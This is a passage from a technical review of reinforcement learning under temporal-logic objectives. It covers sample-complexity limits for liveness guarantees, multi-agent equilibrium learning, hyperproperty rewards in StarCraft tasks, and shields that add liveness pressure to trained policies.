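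For example, suppose a robot must choose between two halls. In one, an exit opens with probability q at each step, and in the other it never opens. Given unlimited time, the robot is certain to escape from the first hall, however small q is. But to have a 95% chance of seeing the exit open at least once, it has to wait about 3,000 steps if q is 0.001, and about 3 million if q is one in a million. Since q can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every case.

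Such a guarantee is therefore impossible for "eventually arrive". It is also impossible for "never collide" over unlimited time, because the example works equally well with a ceiling that may collapse. A guarantee is possible for "arrive within 500 steps". If q is one in a million, the better hall leads to escape within 500 steps only about 0.05% of the time, so choosing the wrong hall hardly matters.

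The theorem doesn't imply that learning usually fails. It is compatible with Hsu and colleagues' convergence proof because that proof assumes unlimited exploration. A designer can also avoid the problem by knowing a lower bound on the transition probabilities, or which transitions are possible. Without such knowledge, a guarantee learned from data needs a deadline, which turns the liveness property into a safety property.

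### Agents with their own rules

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each agent its own formula and a minimum probability of satisfying it. The same researchers developed the contracts for shields, but here the agents' interests may conflict. The aim is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than five percentage points by switching policy.

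Adalat and colleagues also analyze discounting in finite episodes. If all episodes have the same length H, discounting multiplies every policy's reward by γᴴ, so their ranking doesn't change. If episodes end on success, agents prefer earlier success to more likely success. Limiting this distortion to ξ requires a γ of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H), which is about 0.9998 for a 256-step episode and ξ = 0.05. Setting γ to 1 removes the distortion.

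The algorithm gets more out of a sparse reward by replaying recorded experience with the automaton in a different state. In one task, an agent must pick up an apple and never get hit by another agent's beam. An agent that has been hit can't succeed, but the algorithm can replay its later steps as if the hit had never happened and learn from any apple the agent picked up. Five of the eight best results used this technique, though it can't help if no agent ever finds an apple.

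The tasks include a pursuit game with two or three agents and two-player coin collecting. For each task, the table shows the agent and algorithm with the highest success rate:

| Task | What the agent must do | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 2 agents | Keep the intruder from its goal | 10% | 97.9% |
| Pursuit, 3 agents | Reach the goal without a collision | 10% | 97.5% |
| Capture, 2 agents | Avoid the guard and collisions | 50% | 100% |
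| Capture, 3 agents | Avoid the guard and collisions | 80% | 96.9% |
| Coins | Collect a coin of its own colour first | 40% | 50.3% |
| Stag Hunt | Sustain cooperation | 90% | 100% |
| Commons Harvest | Get an apple without ever being hit | 80% | 81.7% |
| Territory | Claim territory before the other agent | 25% | 92.3% |

Each of these results is for one agent in a task, and that agent's success may be another's failure. In the two-agent pursuit, the guard's 97.9% means the intruder reached its goal at most 2.1% of the time. In the two-agent capture task, the guard was supposed to catch the intruder at least 30% of the time, but calculations show that no equilibrium of the required kind allows more than about 18%, so more training can't fix the shortfall.

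After training, Adalat and colleagues fix the policies and run 1,000 new episodes for each of five training runs. With that many episodes, the true probability is within 4.3 percentage points of the measured one with 95% confidence, so the apple picker's 81.7% is too close to 80% to certify. Further training in that task also improved individual agents' results by a total of about 21 percentage points, so the policies were probably not at an equilibrium.

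Nash Q-learning, the only algorithm with a convergence proof, finished just the Stag Hunt, a small repeated game. It timed out after 96 hours on the other seven tasks. The methods that handled those tasks have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

### Formulas that compare runs

Some team requirements relate one agent's run to another's. *HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) expresses these as hyperproperties, which are properties of several runs taken together. For example, a medical drone may have to stay within three cells of a firefighting drone until the firefighting drone reaches a certain corner.

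A strict version of the formula requires this for every pair of runs, while a looser version requires only that every run of the firefighter has some suitable run of the medical drone. In an example with two runs of each drone, three of the four pairs meet the requirement, so the strict version is satisfied 75% of the time. The looser version is satisfied 100% of the time, because one run of the medical drone suits both runs of the firefighter. The looser version gives the team more policies to choose from, but the medical drone has to adapt to a teammate it may not see. A neural network therefore learns to predict the teammate's path from the medical drone's own observations, and the theoretical guarantee assumes that these predictions are accurate.

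Rafieioskouei and colleagues reward the team at every step for how close its runs so far come to satisfying the formula, which avoids the sparse reward of an automaton. They tested the method with standard learning algorithms on nine battle maps from StarCraft, five noisier versions and four firefighting tasks. On one of the hardest maps, six units must hold a narrow passage against a much larger force. One algorithm won up to about 60% of battles there with a formula that encouraged the units to hold the passage, but less than 5% with the usual shaped reward. In a noisy battle with eight units, two algorithms won up to 25% of the time with a formula and never won without one.

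The formulas contain tactical advice, such as attacking the same enemy together, which the usual reward lacks. The gains may therefore come from the advice as much as from the logic. Leaving out the part about shooting enemies reduced the win rate to almost zero. Another formula, for retreating, led to no casualties on a small map, but a team that only retreats doesn't defeat its opponents. The method also works only with discrete actions.

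### Adding liveness after training

*Follow the STARs* also combines correctness with learned performance, by leaving a trained policy unchanged and adding a shield that gradually increases the pressure to make progress. Building the shield requires knowing which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is. From these possible transitions and the formula, an algorithm computes which actions are unsafe and which the agent must take again and again.

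The shield blocks unsafe actions. It also counts the times the agent could have taken a required action but didn't. It multiplies this count by an enforcement setting, adds the result to the action's probability, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a robot goes to its goal with probability 10% and otherwise stays put, and the setting is 0.1. After ten missed chances, the probability of going is (0.1 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 55%. The shield also removes any action whose probability has fallen to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the robot can no longer stay put after 170 missed chances, so it has to go to its goal.

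In tests on 383 small grids, a higher setting made a robot visit the required area more often but reduced its other rewards, especially when the area was far from where it earned them. A designer can change the setting at any time without retraining. The shield guarantees that the robot will satisfy the formula if the model is accurate and the robot starts in a state from which it can do so.

A lunar lander test compared this shield with a purely protective one. The trained policy landed safely but did not steer toward the landing pad. Without a shield, it landed on the pad in 10.5% of 200 runs. A shield that only kept it from leaving the area or landing elsewhere raised this to 31%, and the shield with liveness raised it to 87% at the best setting. The shield gave no formal guarantee in this test because it used a crude grid that left out the lander's speed and tilt.

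The only team in these tests was a pair of cooks in Overcooked who had to keep producing certain soups. The researchers computed shields for kitchens with between 68,000 and 2.2 million joint states, and the largest took about an hour. They report computing times for this task but not how often the cooks succeeded. As with other central shields, the computation would grow exponentially with the number of cooks.
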